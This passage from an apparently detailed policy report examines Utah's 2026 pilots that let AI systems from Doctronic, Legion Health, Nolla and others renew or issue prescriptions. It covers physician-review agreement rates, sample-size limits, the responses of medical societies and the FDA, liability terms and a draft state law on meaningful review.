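The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the Office had started an independent review of the data. A week after the Office's memorandum, the consumer group Public Citizen had warned about relying on such reviewers. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported the board's request for a suspension and argued that physicians under pressure to work quickly might approve whatever an AI recommends. The group also asked for records of when clinicians intervene in, override or reject the AI's decisions.

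The physicians questioned about one in 11 of the renewals the AI recommended, so they were not approving everything. But a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may still lean towards it, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how often that happened. The published accounts don't describe any cases in which physicians decided before seeing the AI's answer.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could repeat its mistakes. Their reasons for disagreeing suggest that missing information was a problem. Physicians who questioned a renewal often wanted something like a laboratory result, the type of information the Office had just conceded that a pharmacy record lacks.

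A more demanding test would retrieve patients' full records for a random sample of requests and ask physicians whether they would still approve the renewals. Option B could make this easier, at least for patients who agreed to share their records. The test would leave out patients who refused, who might differ from those who agreed, but it could show how often the missing information changes a decision.

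Finding out what happened to patients afterwards would require follow-up on side effects, hospital visits and whether they kept taking the drug. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, once it knew more about safety.

### How much a small sample can tell

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gave the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. The pilot was still in Phase 1, which covers the first 250 patients under the signed agreement. If the state was using the stricter version reported elsewhere, which covers 250 renewals in each class of medicine, there could have been well over 1,000 cases. There were probably fewer patients than requests, because Pavelle said many people returned almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription.

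The reliability of these results depends heavily on the sample size. If they covered 200 requests, the AI would have recommended about 144 renewals, and its true rate of agreement with physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 95%. Rare mistakes would be much harder to detect. If the AI made one life-threatening error in every 1,000 renewals, there would be an 87% chance of seeing none in 144. That error rate would matter in a programme that eventually handled tens of thousands of renewals.

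The disagreements will also have different consequences in Phase 3, when physicians will see only the escalations and a small sample of renewals. If the AI performed as it did in the first five months, then out of every 100 requests, physicians would see the 28 it escalated and between four and seven of the 72 it renewed. Most of the six or seven renewals that a physician would currently question would go to the pharmacy without anyone at Doctronic looking at them.

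### Incidents and evidence of benefit

The department's three-month update recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. The department wrote that Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between its AI and physicians as no risk, minor risk or "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah slides later described the risk in such cases as generally mild. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

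The record is good so far, but the AI was working with physicians who could stop its mistakes. The record also includes only harm that someone noticed and reported, and a patient who has a side effect weeks after a renewal may call their own doctor instead of Doctronic.

The evidence of benefit was weaker. The department wrote that it had only anecdotes so far, not robust evidence. People had mentioned help in several languages, round-the-clock availability and immediate answers, and some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient needed a prescription reauthorised. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests that many patients liked the service but does not show that they would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

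Pavelle also said that "friction in the system", which the service might reduce, caused about 30% of the 125,000 deaths a year that the company attributes to patients not taking their medicines. That would be about 37,500 deaths. But Pavelle's examples of friction included patients who cannot afford their medicine as well as those who have run out of refills, and a quicker renewal does little for patients who cannot pay.

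## June and July 2026: medical societies, outside experts and the federal regulator

The five-month results gave national medical organisations something specific to respond to. On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), whose 163,000 members work or study in internal medicine, wrote to the Medical Licensing Board about the pilot. The college's president, Jan Carney, and the head of its Utah chapter, Mary Tipton, signed the letter.

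### A letter to a board that cannot order a halt

The college asked the board to keep pressing for a "cautious, evidence-based approach". It also asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe, effective and equitable. Even then, the college wanted physician oversight, clear accountability and a way to report harm.

The college's letter did not ask for a suspension, so its position was milder than the one the board had ratified in May. Doctronic could have continued Phase 1 under the college's terms, but they would rule out Phases 2 and 3, because the college objected to renewals going ahead without "prospective physician sign-off". In Phase 2, physicians still check every decision, but only after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy.

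The college wrote that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. It noted that the reviewers had rejected some renewals or wanted more information, and saw this as a reason to keep physicians involved. The state could fairly reply that Phase 1 exists to find such cases. The college also wanted to know whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for historically underserved patients. The published results don't answer any of those questions.

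It is unclear whether good answers would satisfy the college. It wrote that AI should "complement, not supplant" clinicians' judgement, which sounds like a permanent objection to Phase 3. But it also described the evidence that should come before autonomous decisions, which implies that some evidence could justify them. The board's April letter was ambiguous in the same way.

The college did not explain why it wrote to a body with no power over the pilot. It seems to have understood the board's limits, since it asked the board to press for caution and oppose a change, which an advisory board can do. It also sent copies to Governor Spencer Cox and to Zach Boyd, whose office can add safeguards or end the agreement. The college therefore lost little by writing to the board, and its letter gave the board's clinical argument outside support while still reaching Boyd.

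### The American Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards

The American Medical Association (AMA) had objected since the launch. In January its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June the association's delegates adopted a broader position. As Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reported, they directed the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in health care, including AI that prescribes. Such tools would have to:

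- work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician
- respect continuity of care
- have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective
- follow appropriate rules, including those on liability and documentation

Doctronic's service would probably fail the first requirement even in Phase 1. The patient starts the request, and the physician who reviews it works for Doctronic and may never have treated the patient.

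The American Medical Association's press release, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". But the association's delegates also ordered a study of how states might regulate and license AI that performs clinical functions. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, one member, Tyroch (2026), had proposed model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against the Federation of State Medical Boards enabling independent licences for AI. Henry's account of the adopted policies mentions neither proposed ban.

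The Federation, whose members are the state boards, had not taken a side on Utah when it announced an AI workgroup in May. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) asked the group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. It will also examine regulatory sandboxes, which were spreading. A June chart from the Federation, cited in slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), lists four states with healthcare AI sandboxes (Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah) and seven more with bills pending. Perrone also names Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI, so the count may depend on what qualifies as a healthcare sandbox.

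On 30 July, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations urged the Federation to go further and push state boards to oppose AI renewals until regulators had reviewed their legality and safety. They also argued that state technology offices should defer to licensing boards on medical practice and patient safety. This would have reversed the arrangement in Utah, where the Office may decide against the board's advice. The Federation could not impose that change. It could recommend that boards oppose such pilots, but Utah's board had already done so.

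More practically, they wanted companies to keep records of what information an AI relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. An outside reviewer could use those records to look for signs that Doctronic's physicians were approving renewals too readily.

### A medical device or the practice of medicine

US states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives told Perrone that they consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to Utah, but some experts think it is a medical device.

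Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, explained why generative AI fits awkwardly into the category of medical devices. The FDA designed its rules for narrow products, such as a program that reads one kind of scan, whose performance it can test on a fixed set of tasks. A generative AI model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients, which makes it look more like a practitioner. Federal law also exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation. Bressman still concluded that Doctronic's use meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance.

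The academics Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh reached a similar conclusion in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In a passage quoted by Public Citizen, they wrote that the system "should probably be considered a device". Gerke, a law professor, discussed the article in *Paper*, a University of Illinois News Bureau news release. She said that if the AI is a device, the FDA would typically have to authorise it before patients used it, even in a pilot.

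Gerke also pointed to a federal requirement that a "practitioner licensed by law" authorise refills, which she reads as meaning a licensed human. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* raises the question of whether AI prescribing might therefore count as "misbranding", an offence with possible civil or criminal penalties.

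Doctronic's best answer to that problem is probably that a licensed physician approves every renewal in Phase 1, but that will not be true of most renewals in Phase 3. Utah could argue that the states decide who is "licensed by law", but Utah never gave the AI a licence, and the Division only agreed not to enforce the requirement to have one.

| Question | Who can settle it | Effect of Utah's agreement |
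|---|---|---|
| May the AI renew prescriptions under Utah's licensing law? | Utah | Permits it, within the agreement's terms |
| Can the Division discipline a physician whose only role is as the named prescriber? | Utah | The Division agrees not to enforce certain provisions |
| Is the AI a medical device that needs federal authorisation? | The FDA, subject to the courts | None |
| Can software authorise a prescription under federal law? | The FDA and the courts, or Congress by changing the law | None; at most, it gives Doctronic an argument |

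The agreement requires Doctronic to follow federal law but, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, does not require the company to satisfy the FDA before expanding. The Office could add that condition, at least before Phase 3, without deciding the federal question itself.

*The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes Doctronic comparing its system to a licensed physician. The comparison supports the company's federal defence but is awkward for the state, which views renewals as administrative work. If the federal defence is right, Utah has authorised a new way of practising medicine without first asking its own medical board. The board would still have no veto, but its complaint about consultation would be hard to dismiss.

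### The FDA's response

An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and that it wanted to encourage innovation while "keeping safety at the center of every decision". The statement fits the hands-off approach the agency had already signalled, but leaves open whether Doctronic needs authorisation.

Doctronic also said little about its dealings with the FDA. In April, Bressman wrote that Doctronic said it had not communicated with the agency, although that might soon change. In July, its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought permission. Adam Oskowitz said they tried "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side", though the company's service depends on a regulatory agreement.

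Without a decision from the FDA, the pilot can continue with its federal status unresolved. Gerke said that what was happening in Utah "might be a violation of the law" and that the agency had taken no enforcement action. She and her co-authors expected nothing to happen unless the FDA acted. The board therefore has little direct leverage on this question either, though it could raise it with the agency. For this reason, Public Citizen and its co-signatories asked boards to coordinate with federal regulators.

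### H.R. 238

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state involved authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it.

The bill was introduced in the House on 7 January 2025. In late August 2026, the legislation tracker Modern Action still listed the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action.

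Bressman saw the bill as a sign that the current law is at least unsettled. Doctronic could point out that the bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, which might imply that it already does. But a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, and even if Congress passed this one, Utah's permission alone would not be enough for Doctronic.

### Bressman's case for evidence before launch

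Bressman accepts that renewing a stable, long-term medicine is less risky than diagnosing disease, and that the task is "ripe for automation". But he objects to letting Doctronic treat patients first and study its performance later. He told Perrone that Utah was mostly accepting the company's word "on good faith".

Bressman would prefer a form of licensing for AI. Like a doctor, a system would have to show competence before it could practise, and regulators would keep checking it afterwards. He doubts that a conventional medical exam would be enough, because a model can pass one and still invent facts, agree too readily with a patient or give different answers to similar cases. He wants developers to measure those faults against national standards before deployment.

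Bressman compares the situation to American medicine before the 1910 Flexner Report, a survey that exposed wide differences between medical schools and led to common training standards. States still license doctors, but they rely on fairly consistent national requirements. No national body has set equivalent requirements for AI, so he thinks companies end up choosing their own benchmarks and persuading regulators to accept them.

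Phase 1 can reasonably be compared to a residency, in which new doctors treat real patients under supervision. But residents have already finished medical school, and doctors must pass standard examinations before they can practise independently. The contract sets no comparable test for the AI. Phase 1 could still supply much of the evidence Bressman wants if the state set such a test and had someone outside the company judge the results.

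Daniel Aaron, the University of Utah law professor, told Perrone that companies could gain in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence", but risked losing public trust and provoking a backlash.

### Access to medicines and the *JAMA Health Forum* analysis

Michelle Mello set out the case for the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, starting with patients who cannot easily get a renewal. She wrote in the abstract that many face physical or financial barriers to seeing a doctor. She expected the problem to worsen as rural areas lose clinicians and the government cuts back Medicaid and health insurance subsidies. Pharmacists generally cannot renew a prescription, and doctors are often not paid for renewing one by email. Mello concluded that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

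The size of the benefit is much less certain. Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that people not taking their medicines leads to more than $100 billion in avoidable medical costs each year, and that about 30% of this is because patients can't get renewals. That would be about $30 billion. It is unclear how much of this faster renewals would prevent, and the same is true of his later estimate for deaths.

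Supporters also argue that Utah can learn things from a real service that it could not learn from a simulation. Allen (2026), a medical student who has published research on AI in health care, wrote in the *Salt Lake Tribune* that other states should emulate Utah's willingness to test new approaches. The *New England Journal* article allowed that AI renewals might help in "carefully defined settings", according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Phase 1 is a fairly safe way to test whether they do, although the state had postponed measuring most of the benefits.

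Mello considered the early physician review, the escalation of complex cases and the limits on using patients' data to be meaningful safeguards, but she found little evidence from before the launch. According to Stanford Law School's summary of her article, she also found no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. The state has since released summary results and the Office has started an independent review, which partly addresses that criticism.

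She also identified a drawback that the board had not mentioned in April. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A patient could get a safe renewal of a blood-pressure medicine but miss the visit where a doctor would have offered a cancer screening. That renewal would still count as a success in an agreement rate. But tying renewals to visits can also leave patients without medicine if they can't get an appointment, so the net effect depends on how many patients would have made the visit.

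### The Cicero Institute's economic argument

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, the approach the Cicero Institute promotes. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, told Perrone that whoever goes first will "take the slings and arrows". He attributes most of the opposition to health workers' economic fears.

Doctors do have such interests. The AMA's planned study of AI licensing will cover the effect on "the profession" as well as on relationships with patients. But Mello's analysis suggests that the incentives around renewals are mixed. Doctors would lose little income if an AI took over requests they now handle by email for free, but they could lose paid visits if patients no longer had to come in.

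Alan Smith, the board's chair, answered the economic argument by insisting that the medical risks are real. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he told Perrone. His answer does not disprove Meier's claim about motives, but a doctor's financial interest does not change the risk to a patient on a blood thinner. Not all the critics are doctors with incomes to protect. Gerke is a lawyer, and Public Citizen is a consumer group, although a union that represents health workers also signed its July letter. Cicero has a tie to the AI industry through its founder, Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the AI software company Palantir.

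Meier's argument would be stronger if applied to resistance to what Doctronic hopes to do next. Oskowitz told Perrone that he envisions AI ordering tests and analysing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. That would threaten far more of a doctor's paid work than renewals do.

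## August to December 2026: a joint working group, more pilots and the end of the first term

The Office and the board started working together more closely while national organisations were writing letters about the pilot. In August, Zach Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the Office had set up a joint working group with the Medical Licensing Board. "We don't want a sense that there's any kind of infighting," Boyd said. By December, the state had authorised several more medical AI pilots, and the first term of Doctronic's agreement had ended.

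### What the working group can do

No membership list, written remit or minutes for the group appear to be public. Boyd's short description gives only the Office's view. The board's September agenda lists an update from an AI working group, presumably the same one, but doesn't show whether members were happy with the arrangement.

The group almost certainly can only advise. The board has no veto to share with it, and chapter 13-72 leaves decisions about agreements to the Office and the agencies that sign them. The Office has made no public promise to wait for the group's opinion before signing a contract or moving a pilot to its next phase. In April the department told KUER that state law did not require it to consult the board. That is still the case, so the Office could stop consulting the group without breaking any law.

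Even so, a small group suits the work better than the full board, because a few members could read the Office's 40 or so proposals between meetings. The full board could hardly have got through them all at its ordinary meetings.

They might also do so in private. A few board members, well short of a quorum, could probably meet the Office's staff without notice or minutes, unless the working group itself counts as a public body. In April, Steinagel and Boyd had criticised the board for acting outside public meetings.

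### The end of Doctronic's first term

Doctronic's 12-month term ended around 24 October 2026. Under Utah Code § 13-72-305, the company had to request any extension at least 30 days earlier, by about 24 September, and the Office would then decide whether to grant it. No request, extension or replacement contract appears in the public record, so the terms of any extension are unknown.

On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic, a blog by Azra Bihorac, described the pilot as running under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which is indirect evidence that the agreement continued. An initial agreement can't last longer than 12 months, so if the blog was right, the Office must have extended the agreement or signed a new one. But the post was mainly about a draft law and mentioned Doctronic in passing, and Bihorac may have assumed that the agreement was still in force.

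If the agreement had lapsed, the Division's promises not to enforce licensing law would have ended too. Doctronic could have argued that a physician still approved every renewal and was therefore the real prescriber. That argument would have failed for any renewal the AI issued alone, and the company would also have had to meet the telehealth rules that the state had relaxed.

It is also unclear whether the Office asked the board about an extension. Neither the law nor the contract required it to. Officials had told KUTV in April that the state would include the board in any future expansion of the programme, but they could argue that an extra year with the same drugs and phases is not an expansion.

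### How many renewals the AI has handled

Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about eight or nine requests and roughly two completed renewals a day across the state. According to a November post by Nonalgorithmic, the figures come from the company's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER published on 22 October.

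The completion rate of 26% (600 of 2,317 requests) is surprisingly low, given that the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the five-month results. The two percentages probably have different denominators. If the AI was still recommending renewal 72% of the time, 600 renewals would correspond to about 830 decisions, and nearly 1,500 requests would have ended before the AI made a decision. Some patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a medicine outside the formulary or given up. "Completed" could also have a narrower meaning, such as renewals that went through without any physician asking for more information.

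Whichever explanation is right, most requests did not end with the AI renewing a prescription. This weakens the argument that the service gives patients quick access to their medicines, although a Doctronic physician may have renewed some of the prescriptions that the AI did not.

In July, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August, according to Fierce Healthcare, and no later public record shows a move to Phase 2.

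The October figures may explain why that hadn't happened by August. The signed contract ends Phase 1 after 250 patients, and the pilot had very likely passed that number by the end of September, when it had received 2,317 requests. The stricter rule the department's spokesperson described requires 250 in each of the nine classes of medicine. If only completed renewals count, at most two classes could have reached 250 by then, because three would need 750, more than the pilot had completed. At the same pace, all nine would take almost three years. The stricter rule would keep physicians involved for much longer than the contract requires, although the popular classes could move ahead separately if the Office allowed it.

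### Ten volunteers review the results

The Office had started an independent review of Doctronic's data by August. In November, Nonalgorithmic wrote that the state was "only now" reviewing the company's figures and was using 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. No findings from the clinicians appear to be public.

Having clinicians from outside Doctronic check its results is better than relying on the company's own physicians. Ten people could also manage the caseload, since 600 renewals would be 60 each. How much they can find depends on whether they see more than the answers and pharmacy data the AI collected. In August, researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic made the same point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* about the AI's escalation rules: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

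The October data also included 13 renewals with safety concerns, in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The number of renewals the physicians had reviewed is unclear. If it was nearly 600, the 13 would be a little over 2%, close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician approved in the five-month results. This similarity suggests that the 13 cases came from Doctronic's own two-step review, not from the volunteers.

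Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The 13 cases don't contradict this, because in Phase 1 a physician should have stopped those renewals before they reached a pharmacy and could harm anyone. In Phase 3, physicians would review only 5 to 10% of renewals, so they would expect to see about one of 13 such cases.

The volunteers still seem to have been working on the review when KUER published its report, two days before the first term ended. If the Office extended the agreement on time, it probably did so before it had their conclusions.

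### Legion Health and a minimum agreement rate

When Utah announced new pilots in October, it had already signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of that agreement lists a minimum agreement rate for each stage, which Doctronic's contract lacks.

A licensed physician reviews Legion's first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians review after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. The company moves to random monthly samples only after meeting both thresholds.

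Doctronic would have failed the first of these tests, because its 91% agreement rate in the five-month results is below 98%. Even the more generous figure of 97% falls short. If unnecessary escalations also count as disagreements, the rate drops to about 85%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Doctronic. Its AI covers nearly 200 medicines for many conditions, while Legion's covers a narrow group and must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The two companies may also calculate agreement differently. If Legion's escalations don't count against it, its AI can reach 98% by escalating every doubtful case, which would be safe but not very useful. The sample of 250 requests is also small. A system with four disagreements in 250 requests could have a true disagreement rate as high as about 4%.

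Still, Legion's agreement shows that the Office can set a number for "consistent safety", the condition it cited to the board in April without defining it. The Office has the power to add the same numerical requirement to Doctronic's contract. Its summary listed both pilots under "Consistent Safety Standards", although of the two signed agreements, only Legion's has a minimum rate.

The summary describes no review of Legion's plan by the board or outside physicians before launch. Like Doctronic, Legion reports monthly to the Office on its renewals, agreement rate, complaints and any harm to patients.

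### Three more pilots in October

In early October the state announced pilots with Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review.

Nolla's pilot is the boldest because its AI issues first prescriptions for acne, whereas Doctronic and Legion may only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. In April, Steinagel and Boyd had told the board that one safeguard on Doctronic's AI was that it could not start a new prescription. Less than six months later, the state was letting another company's AI do that. The medical risk is fairly small, since Nolla offers only topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne.

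ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the oversight plan. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the day's cases afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The company announced its authorisation on Monday 5 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

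Nolla said in its press release that it had worked with both the Office and the "Utah Medical Board" before the launch. It also said that practising physicians, dermatologists and members of the Utah government had reviewed the design before the state approved it. This is the clearest sign that the state has changed its practice. The Utah Medical Licensing Board had asked for such reviews in April, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) had offered to involve the board more in future pilots.

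But this is the company's account, and "worked with" could mean anything from one presentation to months of comments. No public record shows whether the board supported the pilot, asked for changes or took a vote. The company also did not name the physicians who reviewed the design, so this review is as hard for outsiders to check as the one before Doctronic's launch.

People with ties to Nolla will do much of the day-to-day supervision. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, is also on the physician team overseeing the pilot. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, a rate that would be too low to pass Legion's first stage.

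August AI, which makes a health companion app, will authorise routine refills, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women in an online pelvic floor physical therapy programme. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. ASCO AI in Oncology does not describe the board reviewing either pilot beforehand. The board would be an odd choice to review Expect Fitness, because it advises on physicians and physician assistants, not physical therapists.

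In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reported for the television station FOX 13 that the state had also brought in outside evaluators for the new pilots. Four days later, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reported that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health had "signed on" to the state's experiment. Their part in oversight remains uncertain. They may be the evaluators, and would be well placed for the job because they could compare an AI's decision with a patient's full record. But "signed on" could equally mean that they will refer patients, share data or advise the Office.

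### What has changed since January

The clearest changes are in Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It is between the Office, the Division and the company, so the board is still not a party. But several of the contract's terms fill gaps in the agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025.

| Question | Doctronic at launch | Later arrangements |
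|---|---|---|
| Did the board take part before launch? | No | Yes for Nolla, according to the company |
| Which clinicians reviewed the plan? | "Several medical professionals", unnamed | Physicians and dermatologists for Nolla, also unnamed |
| What agreement rate must the AI reach? | None in the contract | Above 98%, then above 99%, for Legion |
| When do physicians check prescriptions the AI has already issued? | No deadline in Phase 2 | Daily in Nolla's second stage |
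| Who approves changes to the safety protocol? | The Office, after consulting the Division | All parties, including the Division, for Nolla |
| May the company's terms disclaim liability for harm? | The contract did not forbid it | No, for Nolla |
| Who evaluates the results? | Doctronic's physicians and the Office | 10 volunteer clinicians for Doctronic; Nolla must share data with auditors the Office has vetted |
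| When does the 12-month term start? | At the last signature | When Nolla's service opens and it notifies the Office |
| Can the board stop the pilot? | No | No |

The Division must sign any change to Nolla's protocol, so it can veto one. Because the board advises the Division, its advice could now reach an agency with that power. The veto may have little effect in practice, because the same executive director oversees the Division and the Office.

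The liability clause addresses a problem the Office found in Doctronic's terms of service in May. Nolla's terms may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and the company had to show the terms to the Office before launch. But the clause is one of the duties the Office can relax in writing, as it can Doctronic's, so the Office could waive it without asking the Division or telling patients.

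Doctronic's position on liability is less clear. According to Nonalgorithmic, the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article reported that the company's terms denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The article came out on 31 August, more than three months after the Office had objected to the first two of these terms. It may describe an older version, since Doctronic revised its terms at some point. An extension in October would have given the Office a good opportunity to hold Doctronic to the same rule as Nolla, but whether it did so is not public.

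The new arrangements give auditors better access to data. Nolla must provide what they need for "statistical validation", with patients' identifying details removed. However, the Office vets the auditors, and its FAQ lists "Foster Innovation" as one of its three objectives, alongside learning about AI and protecting the public. Doctors who doubt that the Office can do all three at once would trust an auditor more if the board had helped choose it.

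### The draft law of 24 November

On 24 November, the Office and state representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft legislation on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. The Office called the text "not set in stone" and asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's December post summarises the draft.

The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider assessing each output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, with the freedom to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking after the patient has received the output, does not count. Phase 1 of Doctronic's pilot meets this definition, Phase 3 mostly does not, and Phase 2 would not if patients receive their medicines before a physician looks at the case.

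Even Phase 1 might not pass, because the draft also rules out review by a clinician who has too little information to judge the output, and Doctronic's physicians work largely from what the AI has collected. Whether a pharmacy history and a patient's answers are enough to renew apixaban, for example, would become a legal as well as a medical question.

AI that acts before a clinician's review, or without meaningful review, would fail the definition but could still operate legally in Utah, though only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. Doctronic could therefore still reach Phase 3, but it would need the Office's continued permission. These agreements are temporary, so the company would eventually need another change in the law to keep prescribing without physicians.

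The draft is stricter on liability. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice. Patients could sue those who control such a system as they would a health care provider, and recover the full amount from any one of them. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable the system. Read literally, that might cover the Office, which can order safeguards and end a pilot, but a court would probably not read it that way because under House Bill 320 the state is not responsible for harm arising from a company's participation.

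According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, an agreement is still a contract among the company, the Office and the agency that regulates the activity, with no separate role for a licensing board. The board can ask for one before the 2027 session, since recommending changes to the law is one of its statutory duties and the state has published its proposal in advance this time.
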